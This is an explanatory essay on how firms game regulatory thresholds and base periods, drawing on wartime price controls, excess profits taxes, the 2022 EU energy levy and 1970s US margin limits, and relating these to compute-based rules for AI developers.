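# Threshold rules and gaming: base periods, self-reporting and the regulation of AI developers

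## What is a threshold rule, and how can a firm exploit delay and self-reporting?

A threshold rule imposes duties or limits only when a measured quantity is above or below a stated line. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. An American business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls outside the enterprise test of the Fair Labor Standards Act and is exempt from its record-keeping duties. In the European Union, an online platform takes on extra obligations once it has 45 million monthly users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert working group to advise the state on AI law, draws on all of these cases because lawmakers also use thresholds to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point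 operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. This total is called the model's training compute.

Thresholds like these are very common. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) cites an OECD count of more than 2,500 policies for small and medium-sized firms. These policies typically depend on a firm's employment, turnover or assets.

Any such threshold gives the firms near it a reason to care about the number itself. Gaming means changing what the regulator measures, when it is measured or how it is labelled, so that the firm meets the letter of the rule without serving its purpose. This is often lawful. Misreporting, which means giving the regulator a false figure, is unlawful. Firms have responded to price and profit controls in both ways, and rules for AI developers that depend on compute, revenue or the developer's own safety tests make some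 of the same tactics possible.

### Why regulators draw lines

The main attraction of a threshold rule is that it is easy to apply. An official only has to compare two numbers, while judging each firm's actual danger would take an investigation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds partly for this reason. A developer can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training starts, so regulators can use it as a first filter and reserve the slower work of testing capabilities for models above the threshold. Firms also gain some predictability, since a company that expects to cross the threshold can budget for the duties.

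Many compliance costs are also much the same whatever the size of the company, so they weigh more heavily on small firms. A duty that costs $2 million a year takes up 2 percent of sales at a firm with annual sales of $100 million, and 20 percent at a firm with sales of $10 million. *Does Size Matter?* (2004) notes that two US federal statutes require agencies to consider exemptions or lighter standards for small businesses.

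Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt, and that the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. He cites evidence from the United States that production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift contributed to dirtier air.

### Which quantity, which period, and who measures

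Whoever writes a threshold rule must decide which quantity counts, over what period, and who measures it. A firm can exploit each of these choices separately.

The quantity in a threshold rule usually stands in for something harder to observe, as a bank's assets stand in for the damage its failure would do. The rule is easier to game when a firm can change the stand-in without changing the real thing, and some quantities are much easier to change this way than others. Pakistan, for example, taxes companies on either profit or turnover, whichever gives the larger bill. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014) estimated from the country's tax records that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income, probably because a firm can shrink its reported profit by overstating its costs, which do not enter turnover. But turnover taxes distort production, so a quantity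 that is harder to fake is not necessarily the better one to use.

The period may be the current year, the previous year, or a base period, meaning an earlier period whose prices, profits or output set the current limit. Unless the regulator measures continuously, there is a delay, called the measurement lag, between a change in a firm's conduct or size and when the rule takes account of it. A growing firm benefits from this lag even if it does nothing to exploit it. Suppose a firm's sales are $60 million, $120 million and $240 million in successive years, and duties apply to any firm that sold $100 million or more in the previous year. The firm passes $100 million in its second year, but the duties do not apply to it until the third, when its sales are four times what they were in the first.

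Quantities also differ in when they can be determined, which *The California Report* calls determination time. A developer can estimate training compute before it trains a model, but test results exist only after development, and user counts only after release. A regulator who waits for user counts can hardly demand precautions during training.

Threshold rules commonly rely on self-reporting, in which the regulated firm measures the quantity and tells the regulator the result. This is often the only practical arrangement because the firm has the records. The risk depends on whether anyone else can check the measurement. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, outsiders can in principle rerun a risk test, but they may have to monitor the developer's computer use to check training compute, and they may have no way to see the size of the training data.

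### Five ways to stay below a line

Suppose a rule imposes duties costing $2 million a year on any firm whose annual sales reach $100 million, and a firm loses $0.3 million in profit for each $1 million of sales it gives up. A firm on course for $103 million can accept the duties or stay below the threshold in one of five ways. It can sell less (real change), move sales into another year (retiming), record them under another heading (reclassification), divide itself into several companies (splitting), or lie about its sales (misreporting).

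Selling less is always lawful, and the arithmetic is easy. The firm gives up slightly more than $3 million of sales, loses about $0.9 million in profit, and saves $2 million. A firm on course for $106 million still comes out $0.2 million ahead. At $110 million the sacrifice would be $3 million, and the firm does better to cross the line and pay. The break-even point lies where the lost profit equals the cost of the duties:

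(sales − 100) × 0.3 = 2, so sales ≈ 106.7

Every firm that would have sold between $100 million and about $106.7 million therefore gains by stopping just short of $100 million. The constant $0.3 million is a simplification, because a firm at its most profitable size usually loses very little on the first sales it gives up and more on later ones. In that case, the range of firms that gain is wider.

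Economists call the jump in costs at the threshold a notch. If every firm chose the more profitable side of the threshold, a chart of firms by sales would show a pile just below $100 million and a gap from there to $106.7 million. Researchers call the pile bunching and use its size to estimate how strongly firms react to a rule. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed the method on Pakistani tax data, using both the pile and the gap.

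Whether a cost is one-off or recurring matters as well as its size. If the $2 million were a single payment on first crossing the line, the firm heading for $103 million would still lose $0.9 million of profit every year by staying below it, and by the third year its total lost profit would exceed the payment. *Size-dependent regulations* (2014), a study of French labour rules that begin at about fifty employees, attributes the behaviour of some firms in its data to a one-off cost of this kind. These firms hesitate when they first reach the line, but it no longer affects them once they have paid.

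A recurring cost can do damage well above the threshold, because a firm that holds back its growth this year starts next year from a smaller base. Jysmä and colleagues show the effect with a simple model. In the model, 10 percent of small firms grow past the threshold each year and 10 percent of large firms shrink back below it, so in the long run half of all firms are large. If the duties deter a fifth of the small firms that would have crossed, only 8 percent cross each year, and the share of large firms settles at 8/18, or 44 percent. Some of the missing large firms would by now have been many times larger than the threshold, so a researcher who looks only at the firms bunched just below it won't count them.

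A firm that stays under a threshold may still be doing what the rule intends. If the threshold is set in tons of a pollutant, a factory that emits less to stay under it has done what the regulator wanted. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes a similar argument for AI: with the same methods, a developer who trains with less compute gets a less capable and so less risky model. Where the measured quantity tracks harm less closely, the result depends on how much the duties reduce harm. In Kaplow's model, a firm's output causes harm whether or not the firm is regulated, and regulation lowers the harm per unit. For the firm that cuts its sales from $106 million to just under $100 million, escaping duties that would have halved the harm from each sale nearly doubles the total harm. If the duties would have lowered the harm per sale by only 3 percent, the firm does less harm smaller and unregulated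 than larger and regulated. Kaplow therefore concludes that the incentive to shrink below an exemption can be too weak as well as too strong.

Retiming leaves the firm's business unchanged. The company heading for $103 million delivers $4 million of December orders in January and closes the year at $99 million. This is normally lawful if the deliveries really take place in January, but a firm that delivers in December and dates the invoice January has misreported. A firm also can't keep retiming indefinitely, because the delayed orders accumulate. If demand stays at $103 million a year, the firm starts the second year with $4 million carried over and, to stay at $99 million, has to push $8 million into the third year and then $12 million into the fourth. Retiming therefore suits a firm that needs to pass a single test date far better than one that faces the same test every year.

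Reclassification means moving an item from one accounting or legal category to another to change how a rule treats it. If the $100 million threshold counts the price of goods but not interest, a firm that sells on credit can lower its prices and charge more for the loans. This is lawful if the label fits the legal definition. Firms sometimes redesign the product itself to fit the label. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015) treats this as a general result of drawing lines between categories of goods, because sellers have a reason to introduce new combinations of features that fall on the lower-taxed side.

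A firm can split into two companies under the same owners, for example one with sales of $52 million and another with $51 million. Under a rule that counts each company's sales separately, this is usually lawful and removes the duties altogether, though it adds some administration. A rule that adds up the sales of affiliated companies removes most of the advantage.

Real firms mix these responses. In 2009 Pakistan raised taxes on partnerships well above those on other unincorporated firms. In *Taxes, Informality and Income Shifting*, Waseem (2013) used the full set of income tax returns for 2006 to 2011 to study responses that include leaving the formal economy, reporting less income and switching to a legal form with lower taxes. An official who checked only for false returns would have missed much of the reaction.

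### When a false figure pays

For misreporting there is a standard condition. A firm gains from a false figure if

gain > chance of detection × penalty

In the example, a false report gains the firm $2 million a year. If the regulator catches one false report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to make lying unprofitable. If it catches half, the penalty only has to exceed $4 million. A smaller penalty can be enough if the firm can get under the threshold honestly by selling less. For the company heading for $103 million, that costs only $0.9 million, so with a one-in-ten chance of detection, any penalty above $9 million makes selling less cheaper than lying.

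The formula assumes a firm that is indifferent to risk and puts no value on honesty as such. It also obscures some practical problems. The chance of detection depends on the size of the lie, since $103 million is easier to pass off as $99 million than $180 million is. A fine cannot take more than the firm owns, so, as Kaplow notes, penalties after the fact tend to work less well against small firms. And where firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, the regulator may not know whom to audit. *The California Report* points to an earlier AI rule in New York that let regulated firms decide they were out of scope, and warns of "widespread null compliance" under such arrangements.

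### When this year's result sets next year's limit

Thresholds often move with a firm's own record, so the firm has to consider how today's figure will affect it later. In the classic case, which Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its plan received a higher target for the following years, which gave its manager less reason to try hard now. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, formalized this as a problem in which the enterprise weighs a higher reward today against more ambitious targets in the future.

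Suppose a factory earns a bonus of $100 for each unit above its target, and the planner sets each year's target equal to last year's output. One extra unit earns the factory $100 now, but it also raises next year's target by one unit. That costs the factory $100 a year later, or about $91 today at an interest rate of 10 percent, so the extra unit is worth only about $9. This is the ratchet effect, in which firms hold back because a good result leads to a harder target.

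Weitzman assumed that the planner's formula was fixed in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that planners usually revise the scheme after seeing the results. In their two-year model, the planner does not know whether a factory is efficient. An efficient factory earns more when the planner thinks it more likely to be inefficient, so it has a reason to produce little in the first year to appear inefficient. To get the factory to reveal its efficiency, the planner may have to pay a higher bonus per unit in the first year than would be sensible if there were no second. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole expected the same problem in taxation and inside firms, wherever one side learns about the other over time.

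The incentive reverses when a higher figure earns a looser limit. If a government announces in March that this year's profits will set the ceiling on profits for the next three years, each extra $1 million booked by December raises the ceiling by $1 million in each of those years. A firm then has a strong reason to pull sales forward and put off repairs. If the base period closed before anybody expected the rule, the firm can no longer change the figure through its conduct and can only argue about how to calculate it.

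The usual shorthand for this is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to Goodhart (2006), a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It applies equally to a notch of $2 million and one of $20,000, yet in the sales example the smaller notch would change the behavior only of firms heading for sales of less than about $100.07 million.

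Measured responses vary a great deal. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching in Pakistan, but most taxpayers just beyond a notch stayed there, even though a slightly lower income would have left them with more money after tax. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found strong ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment, but they nearly vanished when participants could compete in a labour market. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and rejected the ratchet hypothesis for this group. Targets did rise after a good year, as the theory assumes, but managers who had had a good year tended to find the next target easier to reach. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the argument of Freixas and colleagues that a planner's freedom to revise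 the terms is the main cause of the problem.

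## How did firms respond to price freezes and excess profits taxes?

On April 28, 1942, the US Office of Price Administration (OPA), which ran wartime price control, issued the General Maximum Price Regulation. It capped each seller's prices at the highest that seller had charged in March 1942. The regulation covered "virtually everything that Americans eat, wear, and use", except some foods, according to *Victory* (1942), a government bulletin from the Office for Emergency Management.

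OPA announced the order after the base period had ended, but sellers could have expected a freeze. The financier Bernard Baruch had been arguing for a general ceiling, and Congress had passed a price control law in January. A seller who saw the freeze coming had a good reason to raise prices early. According to *Fighting Inflation*, a chapter of an official war history, clothing prices rose 7.7 percent and food prices 4.9 percent between December and March. These were also the first months of America's war, when incomes were rising and consumer goods were getting scarcer, so we can't tell from the increases how many sellers were preparing for a freeze.

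### Why a seller-by-seller base caused trouble

Suppose two shops sell the same shirt, and in March their supplier raises the price it charges both. One shop raises its own price from $2.00 to $2.30 on March 25, while the other waits until April 1. The freeze leaves the first shop with a ceiling of $2.30 and the second with a ceiling of $2.00, though their costs are identical.

Ceilings at different stages of trade also became inconsistent. *Fighting Inflation* describes a retailer whose ceiling for a case of canned asparagus was $1.75 when the wholesale price was $2.00. Canners could not easily charge less, because farm prices and labor costs were each up about 10 percent from the year before. Packers and distributors threatened to strike in May and June, while record crops were in the fields. OPA favored holding the retail price and covering the difference with subsidies, but Congress had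 opposed stricter control of farm prices, and OPA eventually adjusted the ceilings so that the 1942 crop could be sold.

Sellers filed hundreds of petitions claiming hardship. OPA had no general policy for deciding them and lacked the staff to analyze the data. The backlog delayed its work on replacing the freeze with "dollars-and-cents" ceilings, which set a specific price for a product and would have made many of the petitions unnecessary. With a base period, officials can set each firm's limit from its own history, but much of the work comes later, when thousands of firms have a reason to argue that their history was unusual.

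### Lower quality, dearer lines and new products

The freeze fixed the price of a product, but the seller could still change the product. If a $2 shirt used to last twenty-four months and cheaper cloth makes it last sixteen, the cost of wearing it rises 50 percent, from about 8.3 cents a month to 12.5 cents, while the price stays at $2. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff called such changes indirect price increases. A price index misses them unless statisticians adjust for quality.

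Officials could deal with some of these changes by writing a rule. OPA's 1942 regulation for men's suits had a separate calculation for stores that had sold suits with two pairs of pants in the base period and now sold them with one. Such a rule is much harder to write for thinner cloth or weaker stitching. Rockoff found signs of deterioration and similar schemes even in fuel oil, coal and gasoline, though there is little about fuel to change. He took this as testimony to "the ubiquity of evasion", as quoted in an article from the Independent Institute, an American research organization.

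A manufacturer could also obey every price ceiling and stop making the cheap goods. Suppose a dress with a ceiling of $5 cost $4 to make in March 1942, and a dress with a ceiling of $10 cost $7. If cloth and labor costs rise by 20 percent, the profit on the cheap dress falls from $1.00 to $0.20, while the expensive one still earns $1.60. When cloth is in short supply, the firm earns more by using it for expensive dresses.

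Milner, in *Apparel Price Control during World War II*, argues that this happened to American clothing. Makers of cheap dresses and coats struggled to keep up production as their costs rose, while firms with higher price ceilings expanded. Wartime workers had more money, and their demand for better clothes must have played some part. But if it had been the main cause, shops would have had cheap clothing left over, and instead they ran short of it.

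Textile mills did something similar. They had traditionally earned more on printed and finished fabric than on plain cloth, partly to cover the risk that a style would not sell. In wartime everything sold, so that risk disappeared, but the wider margin remained. Mills shifted so far away from plain cloth that makers of friction tape, an electrical insulating tape, sometimes had to use printed fabric.

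By early 1946, OPA was trying to make low-priced goods profitable by letting makers of certain consumer durables charge the full cost of an item plus half of the industry's prewar profit margin. According to OPA's *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946*, this did not attract manufacturers who had other profitable products to make. Manufacturers had little reason to make a low-priced item, even at a profit, if they could earn more by using the same factory for something else.

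New products had no March price, so someone had to choose an older product for comparison. When OPA priced a new Ford model in April 1946, it allowed the producer 48.8 percent more than for the "most comparable 1942 car", according to the price tables in the *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946*. Much of that increase may have reflected real costs. But a manufacturer has an interest in which old model counts as comparable, and it knows the cars better than the official does.

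New firms had no March prices either. Milner finds that new entrants to the clothing trade could claim exemptions from restrictions on established sellers and were prominent among the firms that expanded. OPA later closed some of these gaps. In its guide *Women's, Girls', and Children's Outerwear at Retail*, it told shops that had opened after May 18, 1944 to apply for their maximum prices. But Congress freed retailers from a rule that had limited them to their highest earlier price line.

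One order gave new small manufacturers a simplified way to set their prices, and many of the resulting prices were far above those of established firms. The order also had no provision for revising a firm's price ceilings once it had outgrown the definition of small. OPA added one in March 1946, tightened the definition, and conceded that the omission had been a major deficiency.

In a tied sale, the seller offers a scarce product at its legal price only if the customer also buys something else. Suppose a grocer sells sugar at the ceiling price of 50 cents, but only to customers who also buy a 30-cent jar of pickles. A customer who values the pickles at 10 cents in effect pays 70 cents for the sugar. OPA's regulations commonly prohibited tied sales, but an inspector who looked only at the two receipts would find that both prices were legal.

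Some sellers delayed their sales. Trade reports in early 1946 described mills and dealers holding back yarn and fabric in the hope of a higher price ceiling. Fur dealers held back skins because the price control law was due to expire on June 30.

### How common were illegal sales?

Illegal sales could be as simple as a butcher charging a regular customer more than the ceiling for a cut of meat. Prices in an illegal market can be higher than they would be without controls. According to Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, this is because the buyers are unusually desperate and the sellers want compensation for the risk of punishment.

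Nobody knows how much cheating there was in total. The Independent Institute's article cites the historian Richard Lingeman, who wrote that the authorities charged one business in fifteen with illicit transactions and gave one in five some kind of warning short of prosecution. OPA had only 2,000 to 5,000 investigators for the whole country, depending on the time, so they must have missed a great many violations. But some warnings may have been for minor violations, such as a missing price tag. The figures measure enforcement, so they could overstate or understate deliberate cheating.

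The offenders were often ordinary firms. In *The Black Market* (1952), the sociologist Marshall Clinard treated violations of the price, rent and rationing rules as white-collar crime. Chester Bowles, who ran OPA for much of the war, said that most of its enforcement concerned "hitherto reputable individuals or firms" (quoted in *Black Markets during World War II*).

Penalties did not always increase with the number of violations. A federal court convicted Benjamin Rottenberg on fourteen counts of selling beef above the ceiling price. The government's brief, *Memorandum for the United States*, records concurrent sentences of six months in prison and a $1,000 fine on each count. Because the prison terms ran at the same time, fourteen sales brought the same six months as one. A seller who had already broken the rule once had less to fear from doing it again, apart from the greater chance of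 getting caught.

Large companies seem to have behaved better. Rockoff (1981) looked at a sample of court cases involving big corporations and at former price officials' accounts of their work, and judged the compliance record to be good. Both sources are imperfect, because court cases include only the violations that somebody noticed, and officials may overstate their own success. Rockoff also thought that the good record depended on other wartime controls. Some limited where materials could go, and a steel company would have little reason to charge an illegal price if the government had already decided who would get the steel. Others limited what unions and employers could bargain over.

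Mills and Rockoff (1987) concluded that price controls produced less evasion in Britain than in the United States, mainly because the British government regimented the economy more closely. It controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products at each stage and spent relatively more on enforcement. A firm allowed to make only a few specified kinds of coat can't easily drop the cheap one or invent a new one. But these controls also interfered much more with what firms made.

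*Drastic Measures* (Rockoff, 1984), a history of American wage and price controls from colonial times to the 1970s, documents black markets and other side effects but concludes that controls can do more good than harm in some situations, especially when they are temporary. The responses described above therefore don't mean that the American controls failed.

### The Maximum Average Price plan

By 1945 cheap clothing was so scarce that OPA tried a different kind of limit. The Maximum Average Price plan required clothing manufacturers to keep their average prices no higher than in the twelve months to June 30, 1943. The ceilings on individual products also stayed in force, according to the archive description of *Restoring Fair Pricing*. As part of the same program, the War Production Board, which allocated materials, took control of about 80 percent of the civilian supply of cottons and woolens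 and 75 percent of the rayon, Time reported.

Suppose a manufacturer sold 600 dresses at $5 and 400 at $10 in the base year, for an average of $7. If it now sells 300 of the cheap dresses and 700 of the expensive ones, every dress is at its legal price, but the average is $8.50. To bring the average back to $7, the firm has to sell three $5 dresses for every two at $10. A firm that went over its average incurred a "surcharge", which it had to make up by later selling below the average.

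The *Seventeenth Quarterly Report* says that the plan applied to 424 categories of clothing and some 12,000 manufacturers, with sales of $6 billion a year. OPA analyzed the third quarter of 1945 and found that nine out of ten manufacturers had stayed at or below their limit. Between 50 and 60 percent were below it. The surcharges of manufacturers that exceeded it came to less than half of 1 percent of sales in the categories concerned.

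These figures are evidence against the complaint that firms could not operate under the plan, but they are weaker evidence on whether it brought back cheap clothes. OPA was defending the plan against heavy criticism, and it had granted tolerances and exemptions for many categories because cheap fabric was scarce. It conceded that the plan had not materially rolled back prices. It also claimed that prices would undoubtedly have reached new heights without the plan, which is plausible, but OPA had no comparison group to show it.

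The wool mills, which had an average price order of their own, found a way to meet the average without meeting its purpose. Imagine a mill that in the base period sold half of its cloth at $2 a yard, for inexpensive men's suits, and half at $4. Its average is $3. The mill can now stop making the $2 cloth altogether, sell 60 percent of its yardage at $4 and the other 40 percent as a light women's fabric at $1.50:

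0.6 × $4.00 + 0.4 × $1.50 = $3.00

The average is unchanged, but the expensive cloth has gone from half of output to three-fifths and the cheap men's cloth has disappeared. OPA accused many mills of giving themselves relief by overproducing light women's fabrics when millions of returning soldiers needed suits. The order allowed mills to average different kinds of fabric separately, which would have removed the advantage, but few did. OPA eventually exempted winter-weight worsted suitings from part of the order, so that nobody could blame it for the shortage.

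### The excess profits tax of 1940 to 1945

Price control limited what a firm could charge, and the excess profits tax, which Congress introduced in October 1940, limited how much of its profit it could keep. The initial rates ran from 25 to 50 percent of excess profits. Congress raised them to between 35 and 60 percent in 1941, to a flat 90 percent in 1942, and to 95 percent for 1944 and 1945, then repealed the tax from the start of 1946. From 1942, it also capped a company's combined income and excess profits taxes at 80 percent of its net income, and the government promised to return a tenth of the excess profits tax after the war.

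To calculate its excess profits, a company subtracted one of two credits from its profits, and it could choose which. The earnings credit was 95 percent of its average profit in 1936 to 1939. The invested-capital credit was a percentage of the money invested in the business, at first 8 percent, with lower percentages for large companies later. For example, a company with $20 million of invested capital and average prewar profits of $1 million would have an earnings credit of $950,000 and, at the 8 percent rate, an invested-capital credit of $1.6 million. Choosing the invested-capital credit would shield another $650,000 from the tax. This credit helped companies that had expensive plants and poor profits in the depressed 1930s, while a company with few assets and good prewar profits would choose the earnings credit.

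A new company with little capital did badly under this arrangement because it also had no past profits. So a lack of history, which had helped new clothing firms under price control, could hurt a firm under the tax.

Companies could also raise their 1936 to 1939 average after the fact. The 1942 law let a company raise its worst base year to 75 percent of the average of the other three. For a company with profits of $100,000 in three years and $20,000 in the fourth, this raised the average from $80,000 to $93,750. Section 722 also let a company claim that its whole base period was a poor guide to its normal earnings, for example because of a strike, a flood or a newly launched product. The authorities then had to decide what the company would have earned in normal conditions. The claims took years to settle, and in 1946 the tax authorities set up a special council to deal with them.

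### The ten-cent dollar

A company that has to pay 90 percent on its excess profits can spend a dollar on advertising and deduct it. Its taxable profit falls by a dollar and its tax by 90 cents, so the owners lose only 10 cents:

cost to the owners = $1.00 × (1 − 0.90) = $0.10

A company whose profits were below its excess profits credit paid only the ordinary tax, which was 40 percent for large companies from 1942, so a dollar of advertising cost its owners 60 cents. A company above its credit saved 90 cents of tax on the same dollar, so its owners bore only 10 cents. The postwar refund weakened this effect somewhat, because 9 of those 90 cents would have been returned after the war. A company that trusted the promise would have put the cost at 19 cents.

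An advertisement that costs $1 and brings in 50 cents of extra profit in the same year still loses money, because the government takes 90 percent of that profit too. The same is true at any tax rate below 100 percent. Spending that brings in less than it costs pays off only if the benefit escapes the tax, either because it is not profit at all (a more comfortable office, say) or because it arrives later, when the rate is lower. Suppose the 50 cents arrives in 1947, when a large company paid 38 percent. The owners keep 31 cents, against an after-tax cost of 10 or 19 cents. With the ordinary tax alone, they would have spent 60 cents to get the same 31. The incentive to pad costs under a limit on profit therefore depends heavily on whether managers expect the limit to last.

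Officials worried about this early on. According to *Fighting Inflation*, most members of a cabinet-level committee recommended in April 1942 tighter excess profits provisions and strict use of the existing law against deducting "unreasonable" salaries. The tax authorities could also reject deductions for advertising out of proportion to the business, though they accepted reasonable spending to keep a company's name before the public.

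The evidence that advertising rose because of the tax is weak. American advertising grew during the war, but it kept growing after Congress repealed the tax. Companies with no cars or refrigerators to sell also advertised so that customers would remember them in peacetime, and the government encouraged advertisements that promoted war bonds and saving scrap. We can't tell from total spending how much each motive contributed. A better test would compare companies in the same industry whose profits were just above and just below their credits, because a dollar of advertising cost ten cents after tax only for those above.

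Prewar profits also affected price control. OPA considered whether an industry was earning its 1936–39 rate of return when it decided on price increases. In March 1946, after the excess profits tax had ended, it guaranteed individual cotton, wool and linen mills their own peacetime return, within a range of 3 to 6 percent of net worth. A mill earning less than its guaranteed return could hope to recover an extra dollar of cost through a higher price ceiling. If it did, its customers, rather than the Treasury, would pay for the waste.

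### Korea and the EU solidarity contribution

Congress taxed excess profits again during the Korean War, from July 1950 to the end of 1953. The earnings credit was initially 85 percent of the average for the best three of the four years from 1946 to 1949, so every company could leave out its worst year without having to explain it. The rate was also lower, at 30 percent on top of the ordinary corporate tax. By 1952 the combined rate on excess profits was 82 percent, and a dollar of deductible spending cost the owners 18 cents. In January 1954 it cost them 48 cents, so a company with a calendar tax year had a strong incentive to bring spending forward into December 1953. But the end date was uncertain, because the tax had been due to expire in June 1953 and Congress extended it by six months.

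The European Union used a similar design in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Its solidarity contribution applied to companies that earned at least 75 percent of their turnover from certain oil, gas, coal and refining activities. They had to pay at least 33 percent of the part of their taxable profit that was more than 20 percent above their 2018 to 2021 average. Member states could apply the contribution to profits from 2022, 2023 or both, or use an equivalent national measure.

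The base included the pandemic year of 2020, when many oil companies lost money. A company with profits of €100 million, €80 million, −€60 million and €120 million in the four years has an average of €60 million and a threshold of €72 million. If it earns €300 million in 2022, it pays 33 percent of €228 million, or about €75 million. Excluding 2020 would raise its average to €100 million and lower its tax to about €59 million. A negative average counted as zero.

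When the EU adopted the regulation on October 6, 2022, the base years and most of 2022 were over, so companies had little room to retime that year's profits. They had more room in 2023. A company could bring forward repairs or delay sales until 2024, and a group might try to earn more of its profit in a trading subsidiary that fell below the 75 percent turnover test. Such moves would be hard to detect in the totals, because energy prices fell sharply in 2023 and profits would have dropped anyway. The European Commission had forecast revenue of about €25 billion, but that estimate predates the national laws and does not measure avoidance. In the best-known response, ExxonMobil sued in December 2022 to have the contribution struck down.

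## What did the profit-margin limits of the 1970s do?

On August 15, 1971, President Richard Nixon froze most American prices and wages for ninety days. The freeze began the country's first peacetime program of wage and price controls, which lasted until April 30, 1974. During Phase II, from November 14, 1971 to January 11, 1973, a new Price Commission let companies raise prices if their costs had risen, provided that their profit margin (profit as a share of sales) did not exceed its level in a base period.

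The excess profits taxes of the two wars had applied to a firm's total profit. A margin limit capped profit as a share of sales, so a firm could still increase its total profit by selling more. A firm with a limit of 8 percent could earn $8 million on sales of $100 million, or $16 million on sales of $200 million.

### How Phase II worked

A manufacturer that wanted to charge more first added up the increase in its costs since its last price increase, or since January 1, 1971 if that was later. It then subtracted expected gains in productivity and the saving from spreading its fixed costs over more output. If its cost per unit had still risen by, say, 4 percent, it could raise its price by 4 percent. Shops had a simpler rule, which let them add the same percentage markup as during the freeze to what they now paid for their goods.

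Firms also faced a margin limit. A firm's base margin was its average for the best two of the three fiscal years it had completed before August 15, 1971. For most firms this meant 1968 and 1969, according to *Phase II*, Bosworth's (1972) early assessment of the program. When Nixon announced the freeze, firms could no longer influence their margins for those years, but the years had been profitable. *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt 1977) puts the average pretax margin in manufacturing at 8.6 percent for 1968 and 1969 and 7.0 percent for 1971. The average manufacturer could therefore widen its margin by more than a fifth before it reached the limit.

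The same price standards applied to firms of every size, but their reporting duties depended on annual sales:

| Annual sales | Duties in Phase II |
|---|---|
| $100 million or more | Get approval before raising prices, and report every quarter |
| $50 million to $100 million | Report every quarter |
| Less than $50 million | Apply the rules, keep records and accept a possible audit |

The top tier had only about 1,500 firms, but they made over 30 percent of all sales. In May 1972 the government exempted most firms with sixty or fewer employees, which removed about 5 million firms from the program.

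The Nixon administration wanted to avoid a large price-control bureaucracy, so most firms administered the controls themselves and the Internal Revenue Service audited some of them, much as it does for income tax. This was practical because each firm's limit depended on its own costs, prices and past profits, which it had in its books. Under an industry-wide ceiling, a firm would have had to wait for officials to collect figures from its competitors and set a common price.

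Firm-by-firm rules also made the results harder to check. Bosworth pointed out that the government had industry-wide data on wages and materials, but little it could use to confirm one company's total costs. A company that makes forty products has to divide the cost of its head office among them, and its managers will understand that division better than an official does.

### One firm's price increase

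A hypothetical firm has margins of 9, 7 and 4 percent in its three base years. It can leave out the worst year, so its limit is the average of the other two, 8 percent. In 1971 it sells 6 million lamps at $10 each. Each lamp costs $9.50 to make, of which $7.50 is labor and materials and $2 is its share of $12 million in fixed costs. The firm's margin is therefore 5 percent.

In 1972 labor and materials rise to $7.88 a lamp. The firm forecasts that it will again sell 6 million lamps, so its expected cost is $9.88 a lamp, up 4 percent. It raises its price to $10.40 and expects to keep its 5 percent margin.

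But the economy is recovering, and the firm sells 7.5 million lamps. Its fixed costs are now only $1.60 a lamp and its total cost is $9.48:

margin = (10.40 − 9.48) / 10.40 = 8.8 percent

The firm has earned $6.9 million on sales of $78 million, but its limit allowed only $6.24 million. It has to give up the extra $660,000, for example through refunds or lower prices.

If the firm had forecast its sales correctly, it could not have raised its price, because its cost per lamp fell by 2 cents. Assuming it would have sold the same number at $10, the firm took in an extra $3 million because of its low forecast, and the margin limit recovered only $660,000 of this.

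In practice, firms chose their own sales projections, which were generally quite low, and the commission's staff rarely challenged them, according to *The Effects of Phases I, II, and III on Wages, Prices* (Al-Samarrie, Kraft and Roberts, 1977). Many firms also reported that they expected little or no productivity growth, whether through oversight, ignorance or a deliberate attempt to justify higher prices. In April 1972 the commission replaced these productivity estimates with its own figures for each industry, based on trends from 1958 to 1969, but it had no such substitute for firms' sales forecasts. Some firms may have forecast low out of honest caution, since the 1970 recession was recent, but low forecasts raised the permitted price whatever the motive.

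The margin limit also had a notch, because it did not apply to a firm that had kept all its prices at or below their base level. Suppose another firm has the same 8 percent limit and sales of $78 million, but its costs have fallen so far that it earns 12 percent without having raised any price. It can keep its full profit of $9.36 million. If it raises one price by a cent, the limit applies to all of its sales, and it can keep only about $6.24 million. Such a firm had a strong reason to leave its prices alone, which was what the government wanted. A firm that had already raised prices could also escape the limit by cutting them far enough to offset the extra revenue.

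### What the quarterly reports showed

The reports for the first quarter of 1972 covered about 700 top-tier firms, all of which had raised prices, and 16 percent of them had margins above their limits. The share among all large firms was probably lower. Not all of the firms above their limits had broken the rules, because the limit applied to the whole year and a toy maker or a builder may earn most of its profit in one season. By mid-August, the commission had issued forty violation orders to firms in the top two tiers.

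Another 5 percent of the firms were less than 5 percent below their limit, which for a limit of 8 percent means a margin between 7.6 and 8 percent. That is little bunching just below the limit, but these were early figures, and a firm that expected to exceed its limit still had three quarters to bring its annual margin down. The full-year reports would show much more reliably whether firms bunched there.

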